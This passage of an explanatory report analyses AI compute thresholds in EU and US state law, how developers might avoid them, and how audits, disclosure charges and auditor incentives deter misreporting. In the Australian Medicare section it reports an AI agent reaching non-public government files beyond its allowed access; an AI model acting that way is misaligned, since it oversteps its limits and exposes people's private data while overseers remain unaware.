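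Frontier developers below the revenue line must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a developer with revenue of $499 million that made such a statement would break the law but could not be fined under it.

New York now uses the same two lines, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the law originally also had a training-cost line of $100 million. An amendment replaced the law's compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue line, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.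 Illinois has the same two lines.

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU line and no known model exceeded the American line of 10²⁶ operations, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Both counts are probably well out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research showing that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, a developer at a quarter of the American line would reach it in a year.

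### Why nobody builds just above the line

Suppose crossing a compute line costs a developer 40 million in safeguards and delay, as in the running example. Suppose also that each developer has an ideal amount of training compute, and that falling short of it by x percent of the line costs the developer 0.1x² million.

A developer whose ideal model is 10% above the line would lose 10 million by shrinking it to the line and 40 million by crossing, so it shrinks the model. A developer whose ideal is 30% above would lose 90 million by shrinking, so it crosses and accepts the duties. At 20% the two costs are equal. So nobody builds a model between 0 and 20% above the line, and the developers who would have done so build right at the line instead, which economists call bunching.

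If the duties cost *D* and the cost of shrinking is *k* times the square of the reduction, the width of the empty range is

√(*D*/*k*)

Cutting the cost of the duties by three quarters, to 10 million, would therefore only halve the range, to 10%.

A legal way to avoid the line also makes lying less attractive. For a developer whose ideal model is 15% above the line, shrinking the model to fit costs 22.5 million, which is 17.5 million less than crossing the line and complying. Building the ideal model and misreporting its compute is worth, on average, 40 − 200*p* million more than complying, where *p* is the audit rate. The developer prefers shrinking to lying once the overseer audits more than 11.25% of reports, instead of the usual 20%. If it could stay below the line by rearranging its accounts for 5 million, an audit rate of 2.5% would be enough to deter lying. An overseer that finds no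 false reports can't conclude that the line is working, because developers may have found a cheaper way around it.

### Bunching by Spanish companies

Spain's tax authority uses a fixed, public line: a special unit monitors companies that report more than 6 million euros in revenue. In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez compared the number of companies reporting each level of revenue with the smooth distribution they would expect without the line. They found that companies bunched below 6 million euros to avoid the stricter enforcement.

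Bunching alone doesn't show whether a company sold less or hid some of its sales, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez also examined what companies reported spending on materials and wages. A company that really produces less should need less of both, but reported spending patterns changed abruptly at the line, which fits false reporting better than lower production. Bunching was also stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. Inspectors there have more records to compare, which makes closer monitoring more effective and gives companies more reason to avoid it.

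This method would be difficult to apply to AI developers. It needs data from thousands of companies to establish the usual distribution, whereas three or four models just below 10²⁶ operations could be a coincidence. Many developers also don't publish their training compute. A leading developer might not stay near the line for long either, since training compute that grows fourfold a year increases by 20% in about seven weeks. Bunching seems more likely among developers whose budgets grow slowly. An overseer could learn more by comparing each developer's early training plans with the model it eventually built.

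### What counts as training compute

A developer can stay below a compute threshold without making its model less capable if the rules leave out some of the compute that contributes to the model's abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates typically include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied dataset.

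After pre-training, most models go through fine-tuning, which is shorter training on selected data. A developer could pre-train a model to just below the line and use the rest of the compute for fine-tuning. California's law closes this gap by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through rewards) and other material modifications. The EU also counts fine-tuning, along with compute used to generate artificial training data.

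Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on the finding that 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement researchers can confidently distinguish from chance. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so the rule would spare the many small developers who adapt existing models.

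However, the 15% rule gives developers another line to stay below. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with 1.3 × 10²⁵ has used more than 10²⁶ in total, but the rule would leave it below the American line. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. An improvement in one dangerous skill could matter even if the model's average error hardly changed.

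Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related ways of reusing models can save a developer up to about 90% of the compute, but the results they cite vary widely. In one experiment, distilled models matched others with 60% less compute, and in another, a distilled model used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Some of the other figures are for model size or the number of training steps instead of compute. The 90% estimate is therefore rough, which they acknowledge by calling for research that measures these savings directly.

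A developer could train a teacher model above the line, keep it private and release only a model distilled from it that falls below the line. California's law partly prevents this, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the teacher. But the distilled model may not count as a frontier model, and the company could then release it without the report required for frontier models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the duties to any model whose teacher was above the line, or raising the distilled model's compute figure to account for the compute that distillation saved. With a tenfold adjustment, a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would count as having used 1.5 × 10²⁶.

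Developers could also expand a trained model instead of building a larger one from scratch, which by one estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. With a 76% saving, a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁶ operations could need slightly less than 10²⁶.

Finally, a developer can increase inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer each question. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. This is expensive for a company with millions of customers because it pays for the extra compute with every answer, but it is less of an obstacle for somebody who needs a few very good answers, perhaps to plan a cyberattack. Neither the Californian nor the EU line counts the compute a model uses after release.

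### A standard for counting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose that developers count all of a project's compute and technical costs, including those of discarded versions and teacher models. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which served as V3's teacher.

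Developers could leave two kinds of compute out of their totals. The first is the compute behind free, openly available models and datasets made by others, which is often impossible to trace. A developer's own recent open releases could still count, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then download it as a free resource. The second is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks, so that the line doesn't discourage this work. Developers would have to show that the work does not also make the model more capable.

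Under the other principles, developers could estimate figures they can't measure exactly, but they would have to justify each estimate and exception in an itemised report. The law would have separate lines for cost and compute, and regulators would update the lines and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

A detailed standard makes audits more useful because it turns some accounting tricks into false reports. A developer can leave out a teacher model and still report truthfully if the law doesn't require it to list them. Once the law requires a full list, leaving one out is a false statement that an auditor can catch and a court can punish.

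Under the standard, a developer could still distil someone else's powerful open model without counting the compute used to train it. The exception for safety work also gives developers a reason to describe ordinary training as safety training, and an auditor may find it hard to prove otherwise. Casper and colleagues accept that some grey areas are inevitable.

Counting discarded work also has a drawback. A developer that runs many failed experiments would cross the line sooner than one that succeeds at the first attempt, even if their final models were equally capable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues reply that leaving them out would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

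### The debate over compute lines

Supporters see compute as a first filter, so crossing the line should lead to closer scrutiny, not to the conclusion that a model is dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards. A compute line also spares small companies and universities, since large training runs are expensive.

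Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model. Start-ups could not afford these tests, most of which would find nothing. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are only available after release, which may be too late.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that developers already want to use less compute because it costs money. A compute line gives them another reason to find more efficient methods. Companies generally want to grow, however, so they are less willing to stay below a line based on size. The Spanish evidence suggests a limit to this argument, since a company can under-report its sales instead of reducing them. But audits can deter under-reporting because it is false reporting, whereas training a model more efficiently is legal.

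*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the AI developer Cohere, argues that compute is a poor guide to either ability or risk. Better data and training methods can improve a model without more compute, and risk also depends on how people use it. Cohere notes that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. This is weaker evidence against compute lines than it seems, because parameter count measures a model's size, not its training compute, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if it trains on more data.

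Progress in training methods is a stronger objection. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that better methods for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations three years later, which is below even the EU's line. If the line stays fixed, developers could build equally capable models below it without trying to avoid it.

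The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hyperdimensional accepts that reporting requirements could still apply to the largest training runs, and Transformer agrees that compute alone should not decide whether a company may release a model. A compute line is most useful if dangerous abilities first appear in the largest models, because it gives regulators early warning. It is less useful for controlling those abilities once smaller developers have caught up.

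Transformer also confidently argues that developers won't hide large training runs, because it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions on a model and also lying about it to the government. But this argument has little bearing on distillation or extra inference compute, which don't require lying.

### Changing the line

The simplest way to reduce bunching is to phase the duties in. If their cost rises evenly from 0 at the line to 40 million at twice the line, a developer in this range saves 0.4 million for each percentage point by which it shrinks its model. It stops after two points, because shrinking further would cost more than it saves. Only developers with ideal models less than 2% above the line now build right at it, instead of all those up to 20% above. The original empty range disappears, and a new one of only about two points forms around where the duties reach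 their maximum.

Some duties, such as reporting an incident, are hard to divide. A law could instead add duties in steps, starting with basic disclosures, then safety tests, then an independent audit. Each step would create its own empty range, but a narrower one.

A lottery would have the same average effect as phasing in the duties. After each developer had finished training, the overseer could draw the line at random between the current value and twice that value. A developer 50% above the current line would have a 50% chance of facing the full duties. However, developers would not know their duties before training, and California's law directs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that let them know this.

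Random audits below the line deter developers from falsely claiming to be below it, but they do much less to stop legal avoidance. Suppose the overseer randomly tests a quarter of the models below the line and imposes the full duties on those it finds dangerous. If a developer knows its model would fail, staying below the line saves it 30 million on average instead of 40 million. The empty range shrinks only from 20% to about 17%. Halving the range would require testing three quarters of the models, because a developer that legally stayed below the line and fails the test faces the full duties but no added penalty. The tests could still be worthwhile for finding dangerous small models.

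Using several indicators makes avoidance harder only if each one can trigger the duties alone. In Casper and colleagues' example, a developer can save compute by paying people to produce training data, or save money by having machines generate it. If the cost line and the compute line each trigger the duties, the developer has to stay below both to avoid them. California's main duties apply only to developers above both a compute line and a revenue line, which exempts more small companies but also lets a developer avoid the duties by staying below either line.

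Lines also need updating as technology changes. The European Commission can amend the EU line and add other indicators. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature decides whether to make them. Raising the line keeps the number of regulated developers small, and Hyperdimensional warns that a fixed line would eventually cover much of the industry as compute becomes cheaper. Lowering the line catches capable models that need less compute. An overseer could avoid choosing between the two by setting several lines with different duties, with early testing for the largest models and lighter checks for smaller ones.

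### When a weak rule reduces safety

A rule may also change how much safety work other companies do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can make the model safer at its own expense, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

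In the paper's simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The general-purpose developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will make up the difference. The specialist pays about 0.240 and receives 0.245 in revenue, so it still makes a small profit. The general-purpose developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875, and the final product is less safe than it was without the rule. With these payoffs, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter.

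If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the general-purpose developer and 1 from the specialist, the final level doubles to 1. Both companies also earn more, 0.25 each. They would have liked to agree on this beforehand, but without regulation the specialist would gain by adding less safety than it had promised.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for specialists can backfire in this version whenever both companies get some of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose both safety and performance. But the result depends on the general-purpose developer moving first, investing in safety voluntarily and being able to leave that work to the specialist. The last condition may fail if the specialist can't remove a dangerous ability from a model it didn't train. The simple version also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety, which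 is unlikely when most of the harm falls on other people.

In the model, everybody obeys the rule, so there are no false reports or audits, and the minimum applies to safety, not compute. The compute lines in the EU and the American states mainly target the companies that train large models, not the specialists that adapt them. In the simple version of the model, a minimum of 0.5 for the general-purpose developer alone would raise the final safety level to 0.75. The backfiring result is therefore a stronger argument against regulating only the uses of AI than against these compute lines.

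## How should past audits and voluntary disclosures affect the next audit?

Developers that file reports for years build up records of passed audits, failed audits and problems they disclosed themselves. The overseer can use these records to decide whom to audit next, when, and how heavily to punish. Developers will anticipate this when they decide what to report.

### Auditing past offenders more often

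In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, even though the government rarely punished violations. In one of his examples, cited in *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), Connecticut's regulator knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases, and these averaged $221.

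Harrington's explanation was that an agency can divide companies into two groups. It audits the ordinary group rarely, and a company it catches there pays no fine but moves to a watch group. The agency audits the watch group more often and fines any violator it finds there, but it returns companies to the ordinary group once it finds them complying. A company in the watch group therefore has an incentive to comply, both to avoid the fine and to return to the ordinary group sooner.

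Suppose a misreport is worth 40 million to a developer, as in the running example, but the law caps the fine at 50 million and the developer keeps its gain even if caught. An overseer that treats all reports alike has to audit 80% of them to deter misreporting. Suppose it instead audits 10% of reports in the ordinary group and 40% in the watch group, and when audits find watch-group developers honest, it returns a quarter of them to the ordinary group.

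In the ordinary group, a developer misreports every time, because a first offence costs nothing, and the overseer catches it after ten reports on average. If the developer is honest on watch, it has a 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 chance of release after each report, so it stays on watch for ten reports on average. It therefore gains 40 million on half of its reports, an average of 20 million per report. If it misreported on watch too, it would never leave and would earn 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 20 million per report. A watch-group audit rate slightly above 40% therefore makes honesty on watch the better choice, provided the developer cares about later reports as much as the current one.

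The overseer audits only 25% of reports on average, and half of all reports are honest. If it audited the same share without dividing developers into groups, the average fine would be 12.5 million and every report would be false.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, finds a version that needs fewer audits. The agency moves companies into the watch group at random and audits no one in the ordinary group. In the example, the overseer could move 40% of ordinary developers to the watch group after each report, audit 40% of reports there, and release every developer it finds honest. Half of the reports would still be honest, but the overseer would audit only 20% of all reports. Friesen notes that random transfers can't achieve very high rates of compliance, or any compliance where obeying is very expensive compared with the fine.

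A false-report rate of 50% may be tolerable for minor pollution, but it would be a poor result for AI oversight. Under the running example's payoffs, Harrington's scheme would cost the overseer about 47 million per report, compared with 4 million for auditing 80% of all reports. The scheme makes sense only for an overseer that can't afford those audits.

Friesen also shows that dividing companies into groups does not reduce the number of audits needed for full compliance. A company that always obeys bears the same costs in both groups, so it has no reason to avoid the watch group. The agency must then audit the ordinary group as often as it would without the groups.

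This changes if being on watch is costly even for an honest developer. Suppose the overseer fines offenders in both groups, and being on watch costs a developer another 50 million in delays and staff time. Getting caught then costs 100 million instead of 50 million, and the deterrence rate in the ordinary group falls from 80% to 40%. If every developer is honest, the watch group stays empty and the overseer pays for no extra audits. But a false alarm would put an honest developer on watch, so the overseer should confirm its findings first.

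Raymond (1999) points out in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's results depend heavily on all companies being identical and on the agency knowing their compliance costs. In the example, a developer that gains 50 million from a misreport, instead of 40 million, would misreport even on watch. The scheme also makes developers with the least to gain less honest. One that gains only 10 million would be honest if the overseer audited 25% of all reports, but under Harrington's scheme it misreports whenever it is in the ordinary group.

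Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in a laboratory where participants moved between two groups. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts. They attribute this to people making mistakes when working out their best choice. An overseer should therefore not expect a developer's behaviour to switch at exactly 40%.

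The real-world evidence for the scheme is indirect. High compliance with few fines could also result from an agency tolerating violations in one area in return for compliance in another, according to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* (1999). Suppose obeying each of two rules costs a company 15 and the fine for breaking either is 10. The company would break both and pay 20 in fines. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the company accepts, because 15 is less than 20. But the same offer would make a company that already obeys both rules obey only one.

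Compliance may also have been lower than it looked. Heyes notes that agencies usually count a company as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. In 1979, the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

An overseer can sort developers by factors besides their audit results. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes considering whether a company has adopted cleaner technology, which would encourage adoption as well as deter violations. An AI overseer could similarly audit developers less often if they installed tamper-resistant logs.

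### Fixed dates and surprise audits

Two developers that face the same number of audits may behave very differently if only one of them knows the dates. Suppose a developer has promised to run a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Switching the filter off saves it 1 million a month, but it loses 20 million if an audit finds the filter off. If the overseer audits every December, the developer needs to run the filter only in December. If the overseer instead audits each month with probability 1/12, there is still an average of one audit a year, but each month with the filter off costs the developer an expected 1.7 million or so, more than the 1 million it saves.

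*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses the term "window dressing" for preparing for a known inspection date and relaxing afterwards. In its model, a company's profits depend on its reputation for quality, and each inspection makes its current quality public. The company's incentive to make an effort depends on how soon an inspection might come. A constant chance of inspection keeps this incentive equally strong at all times, so it is the cheapest way to ensure effort.

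However, a regulator may also want to use what it learns from inspections in its own decisions. In that case it does better to inspect at regular intervals, because quality has probably not changed much soon after the last inspection, and another one would tell the regulator little. Varas and colleagues give the example of American aircraft, which have certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, whereas restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random.

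If both purposes matter, the best policy starts with a fixed break after each inspection. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some companies immediately and puts the rest in a pool from which it draws at a constant rate. Companies in the model pay no fines, but Varas and colleagues expect that fines would make it easier to ensure effort and so favour scheduled inspections.

Fixed dates are also less of a problem if audits can uncover past violations. Running the filter in December doesn't help a developer whose logs show that it was off from January to November. The choice between fixed and random dates then depends on whether a violation shortens or prolongs the project.

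Suppose neglecting safeguards creates a 10% chance each month of a public accident that ends the project. If the overseer schedules an audit after 12 months, only 28% of negligent projects last until the audit. If it instead audits after either 1 month or 23 months, with equal probability, the average wait is the same, but the audit reaches 49% of negligent projects. Random dates therefore deter neglect more strongly when the developer's main task is preventing accidents.

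Fixed audit dates work better than random ones when honest teams can finish the project before the audit. Suppose an overseer funds research that an honest team has a 10% chance of finishing each month, while a team that diverts the money never finishes. If both timetables expose a dishonest team after 12 months on average, the overseer has to audit 28% of honest teams with the fixed date and 49% with the random one.

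*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that knows the audit dates. The company reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds and may overstate it by 0.05. The harm is the overstatement multiplied by the number of people the report covers, added up over the rounds without an audit. The table compares a company that always overstates its score with one that is honest whenever it expects an audit.

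| Audit plan | Always overstates: caught | Always overstates: harm | Honest in audited rounds: caught | Honest in audited rounds: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Round 6 | 550 | Never | 550 |
| Every third round | Round 3 | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Four random rounds, known in advance | Between rounds 2 and 3 on average | 400 | Never | 400 |
| Two planned audits, then every round after a suspicious result | Round 5 | 200 | Never | 500 |

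The last plan uses the company's record, much as Harrington's scheme does. It halves the harm from a company that always overstates its score, compared with auditing every third round. But a company that knows the audit dates never produces a suspicious result, so the overseer carries out only the two planned audits, and the harm is greater than with four audits. An overseer that audits more after bad results should therefore also keep some routine audits unpredictable.

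The simulation doesn't test secret audit dates, because the company knows even the random dates. Burnat and Davidson expect that secret dates would stop the company from reliably avoiding detection. They based the simulation on published summaries of EU content-moderation reports, and its companies follow fixed strategies instead of looking for the best response to each plan.

### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

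An overseer can skip some audits if developers disclose problems themselves. In Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), *Relational enforcement*, inspections follow a regular cycle, but the inspector suspends them while a company admits it is not complying. There is little point in paying for an inspection to confirm what the company has already said.

Suppose a developer has an incident it should report. If it stays silent, there is a 0.2 chance that an audit exposes the incident and costs it 160 million, so silence costs 0.2 × 160 = 32 million on average. If the overseer charges 31 million for disclosure, the developer does better by disclosing.

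The charge also preserves the developer's reason to prevent incidents. If a precaution costs 30 million, the developer will take it whether an incident would cost it 32 million or 31 million. If disclosure were free, the developer could skip the precaution and report any incident afterwards.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of such a scheme. First, the authority doesn't need to detect violations that people report. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have had an incident. Without the scheme, the overseer audits 20 developers and finds six incidents on average. With it, the overseer learns of all 30 incidents and audits only a fifth of the other 70 developers, which saves six audits, or 30 million. Second, people who report face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. A cautious developer would prefer paying 31 million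 to a one-in-five chance of losing 160 million.

The charge for disclosing a lie has to be higher if the developer has already profited from it. In the running example, a developer whose misreport escapes an audit is 40 million better off than an honest one. If it could then disclose the lie for 31 million and keep its gain, misreporting would earn it 9 million. An audit would cost it 200 million, taking it from +40 million to −160 million. At an audit rate of 21%, staying silent costs 42 million on average, so the overseer can charge 41 million for disclosure. The developer then does better by disclosing than by staying silent, but is still 1 million worse off than if it had been honest from the start.

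The scheme can't make up for weak audits. If an audit exposes a hidden incident only one time in ten, hiding an incident costs a developer 3.2 million on average, and developers will disclose only if the charge is lower. Such a small charge gives them little reason to prevent incidents.

Developers may also stay silent because disclosure has other costs. Suppose the resulting lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer 50 million, and the 160 million already includes these losses. At an audit rate of 20%, the developer would stay silent even if the overseer charged nothing for disclosure. With no charge, it would disclose only if the overseer audited more than 31% of reports. The overseer could also reduce these losses by keeping disclosures confidential, but then customers would not learn about the risk.

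Raising the penalty for an incident can discourage companies from reporting it. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which companies that report a broken pollution filter also have to repair it. If the fine for the broken filter is too high, companies stop reporting, and more filters stay broken. The penalty for failing to report a problem should therefore be considerably higher than the penalty for a problem the company discloses. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose problems (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024, *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*). Similarly, the clothing company Levi's ends its contract with a supplier that hides a problem but works with one that discloses it.

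An overseer could instead reward disclosure with fewer future audits. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) presents a model in which this reward leads companies to examine themselves, fix problems and disclose them more often. But the audit rate has to stay high enough to deter misreporting. In the running example, cutting it from 30% to 20% would do no harm, but cutting it from 20% to 10% would make the next misreport worth 20 million on average. Developers might also disclose trivial incidents to reduce the scrutiny of serious ones.

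### The Australian Medicare case

Developers can disclose only what they know. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI didn't know about the access before August, so its silence until then was not a misreport. A lower charge for disclosure would have made no difference during those weeks. Better monitoring of its agents might have, but the scheme described above gives a developer little reason to pay for monitoring. If an undiscovered incident costs the developer 32 million on average and a disclosed one costs 31 million, finding the incident saves it only 1 million. The developer has even less reason to look if the overseer punishes only those that knew about an incident.

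When a disclosure deadline starts also matters. OpenAI told the government about the access 10 to 40 days after learning of it, depending on which day in August it found out. The disclosure would have met a fifteen-day deadline counted from discovery only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August. If the fifteen days had started at the access itself, the disclosure would have been at least eight weeks late.

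Counting from discovery is fairer to a developer that was looking carefully, but it rewards one that looks slowly and gives developers a reason to lie about when they discovered an incident. An overseer could require developers to keep records of internal alerts, and could check those records after each disclosure. It could also substantially lower the charge for incidents that a developer finds and reports within days, to make monitoring worthwhile. The dates of the Medicare case alone do not show whether OpenAI could have found the access sooner or had good reasons for the time it took to report it.

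### Hiding and redesigning violations

More frequent audits may lead developers to put more effort into hiding violations. Suppose an audit always exposes an incident that the developer hasn't hidden, but only half the time if the developer has spent 10 million to hide it. Exposure would cost the developer 160 million. At an audit rate of 10%, hiding the incident saves the developer 8 million on average, which is less than the 10 million it costs. At 20%, hiding saves 16 million on average, so the developer would hide the incident. The overseer would then have a 10% chance of exposing it, the same as before it doubled its audits.

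More thorough audits avoid this problem. If the overseer still audits 20% of reports but exposes 90% of hidden incidents, hiding them saves the developer only 3.2 million, so it won't hide them. Heyes draws the same conclusion from his own earlier model. He finds that where companies can make themselves harder to inspect, an agency should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard theory suggests.

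Companies can also hide a problem by making their reports less precise. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company bases its fairness score on 100 people instead of 1,000. The auditor allows for more random error in a small sample, so the gap it tolerates grows from about 0.03 to 0.10, and an overstatement of 0.05 passes even if the auditor checks every round. Requiring a sample of at least 500 exposes the company at the first audit. But this rule would also catch honest companies with few users, and it doesn't help the people the company has already left out of its report.

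Wang and colleagues study how to encourage disclosure when companies can hide problems. They give the example of Volkswagen, which developed software to cheat emission tests instead of paying for cleaner engines. In their model, a company discovers a problem at a random time and can disclose it, pay to hide it or quietly fix it. The overseer commits to an audit schedule and a charge for disclosure, and covers the rest of the cost of fixing a disclosed problem. Wang and colleagues prove that the overseer has an optimal policy under which the company always discloses immediately.

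If hiding a problem makes audits useless, the charge for disclosing it can't exceed the cost of hiding it, or the company will hide it. The best policy then runs in cycles. Each audit is followed by a fixed period without audits, during which the charge rises so that the company gains nothing by waiting to disclose. Once the charge reaches the cost of hiding, the overseer uses random audits to discourage delay instead. After the next audit, the charge drops and the cycle starts again. In the paper's numerical example, with a hiding cost of 5 and a maximum fine of 10, the charge rises from about 1.4 to 5 before the random audits begin.

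These audits are useful even though a developer could defeat them, because the charge is low enough to make disclosing an incident at least as attractive as paying to hide it. But if hiding is cheap, the overseer has to accept a low charge. If a developer could hide an incident completely for 10 million, the charge of 31 million in the earlier example would have to fall below 10 million.

When hiding is imperfect and fairly expensive, fixed audit dates are best if fixing the problem costs at least as much as the maximum fine. Random audits are best if fixing it costs less, because the company might otherwise fix the problem secretly. Wang and colleagues also calculate that as audits become better at exposing hidden problems, the best audit frequency first rises, because each audit is worth more, and then falls, because fewer audits are enough.

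A company may also respond to a penalty by changing its violation just enough that the overseer has to detect it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that invests in detection and a company that can pay to redesign a harmful practice after each penalty. When penalties are limited, there are three possible equilibria: the company complies from the start, stops once the regulator catches it, or keeps redesigning. AI monitoring can move the company from endless redesign to stopping after the first penalty, but only if the regulator invests more than a minimum amount.

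Suppose a harmful practice earns a developer 5 million a month until the overseer detects it. The developer then pays a penalty of 20 million and can redesign the practice for 10 million. Redesigning is worthwhile if the new version will go undetected for more than six months, because it will then earn more than the 30 million needed to cover the redesign and the next penalty. If better monitoring cuts the average detection time from twelve months to eight, the developer keeps redesigning. The harm continues all year, and the overseer handles 1.5 cases a year instead of one. If monitoring cuts the time to five months, the developer stops after the first penalty.

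Jin and colleagues find that the regulator needs to invest even more if AI makes redesigning cheaper for the company. In the example, if redesigning cost 2 million instead of 10 million, the regulator would have to detect each version within 4.4 months, so five months would no longer be enough.

The regulator may also lack the staff to review everything its AI monitoring flags, in which case false alarms matter as much as detection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 model updates break the rules, and the monitoring system flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless ones, for a total of about 59 flags. If the staff can review only 30, chosen at random, they will find between four and five violations on average. Reducing false alarms to 2% of harmless updates would leave about 29 flags, so the staff could review them all and find all nine violations.

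## What if the auditor has incentives of its own?

So far, we have assumed that the auditor wants what the overseer wants. That is less likely when the developer hires and pays the auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor can save money by testing carelessly, and it can keep a client by leaving a misreport out of its findings.

An auditor that reports only half of the misreports it could expose deters no better than one whose tests miss half of them, so the deterrence rate in the running example doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. But better tests help only when the auditor is missing misreports, not when it finds them and keeps quiet.

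### When honesty pays for the auditor

Suppose an auditor has found a misreport, and the developer will hire somebody else next year if the auditor reveals it. Let *V* be the future profit the auditor would lose, *q* the probability that the overseer re-checks the audit, and *L* the auditor's penalty for a false clean report, including any fine and the loss of other clients. If a re-check always exposes the auditor, which then loses this client too, hiding the misreport earns it (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* more than honesty does. Honesty is at least as good when

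*q* ≥ *V* / (*V* + *L*)

This is the formula for the deterrence rate, applied to the auditor. If the client is worth 10 million to the auditor and the penalty is 40 million, the overseer has to re-check 20% of audits. If the penalty is 90 million, 10% is enough. Auditors examine 20% of developers' reports, so at the 10% rate the overseer's own staff re-check 2% of all reports.

Bribes are harder to deter. In the running example, the auditor's silence is worth 200 million to a developer that has misreported, while the client is worth only 10 million to the auditor. Together, the developer and the auditor gain 210 million from silence if nobody re-checks the audit, and lose an extra 40 million if somebody does. To deter every bribe, the overseer would have to re-check 210/250, or 84%, of audits. With a re-check rate of 20%, the auditor's penalty would have to be 840 million, which is probably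 more than an auditing firm could pay.

To catch a careless auditor, the overseer has to repeat some of the auditor's measurements, or plant a false record with the developer's help and see whether the auditor finds it. Checking only whether the verdict was right is a weak deterrent. Suppose an auditor can save 3 million by skipping the tests and writing a clean report. If 6.25% of developers' reports are false and the overseer re-checks the verdict in 20% of audits, the auditor has a 1.25% chance of being exposed, so the penalty would have to exceed 240 million to deter this. If every developer is honest, these re-checks never expose the auditor, because the clean report is always correct.

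### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test a reform of auditors' incentives. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor each year to visit in three different seasons and measure air and water pollution. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any that filed false reports.

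But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

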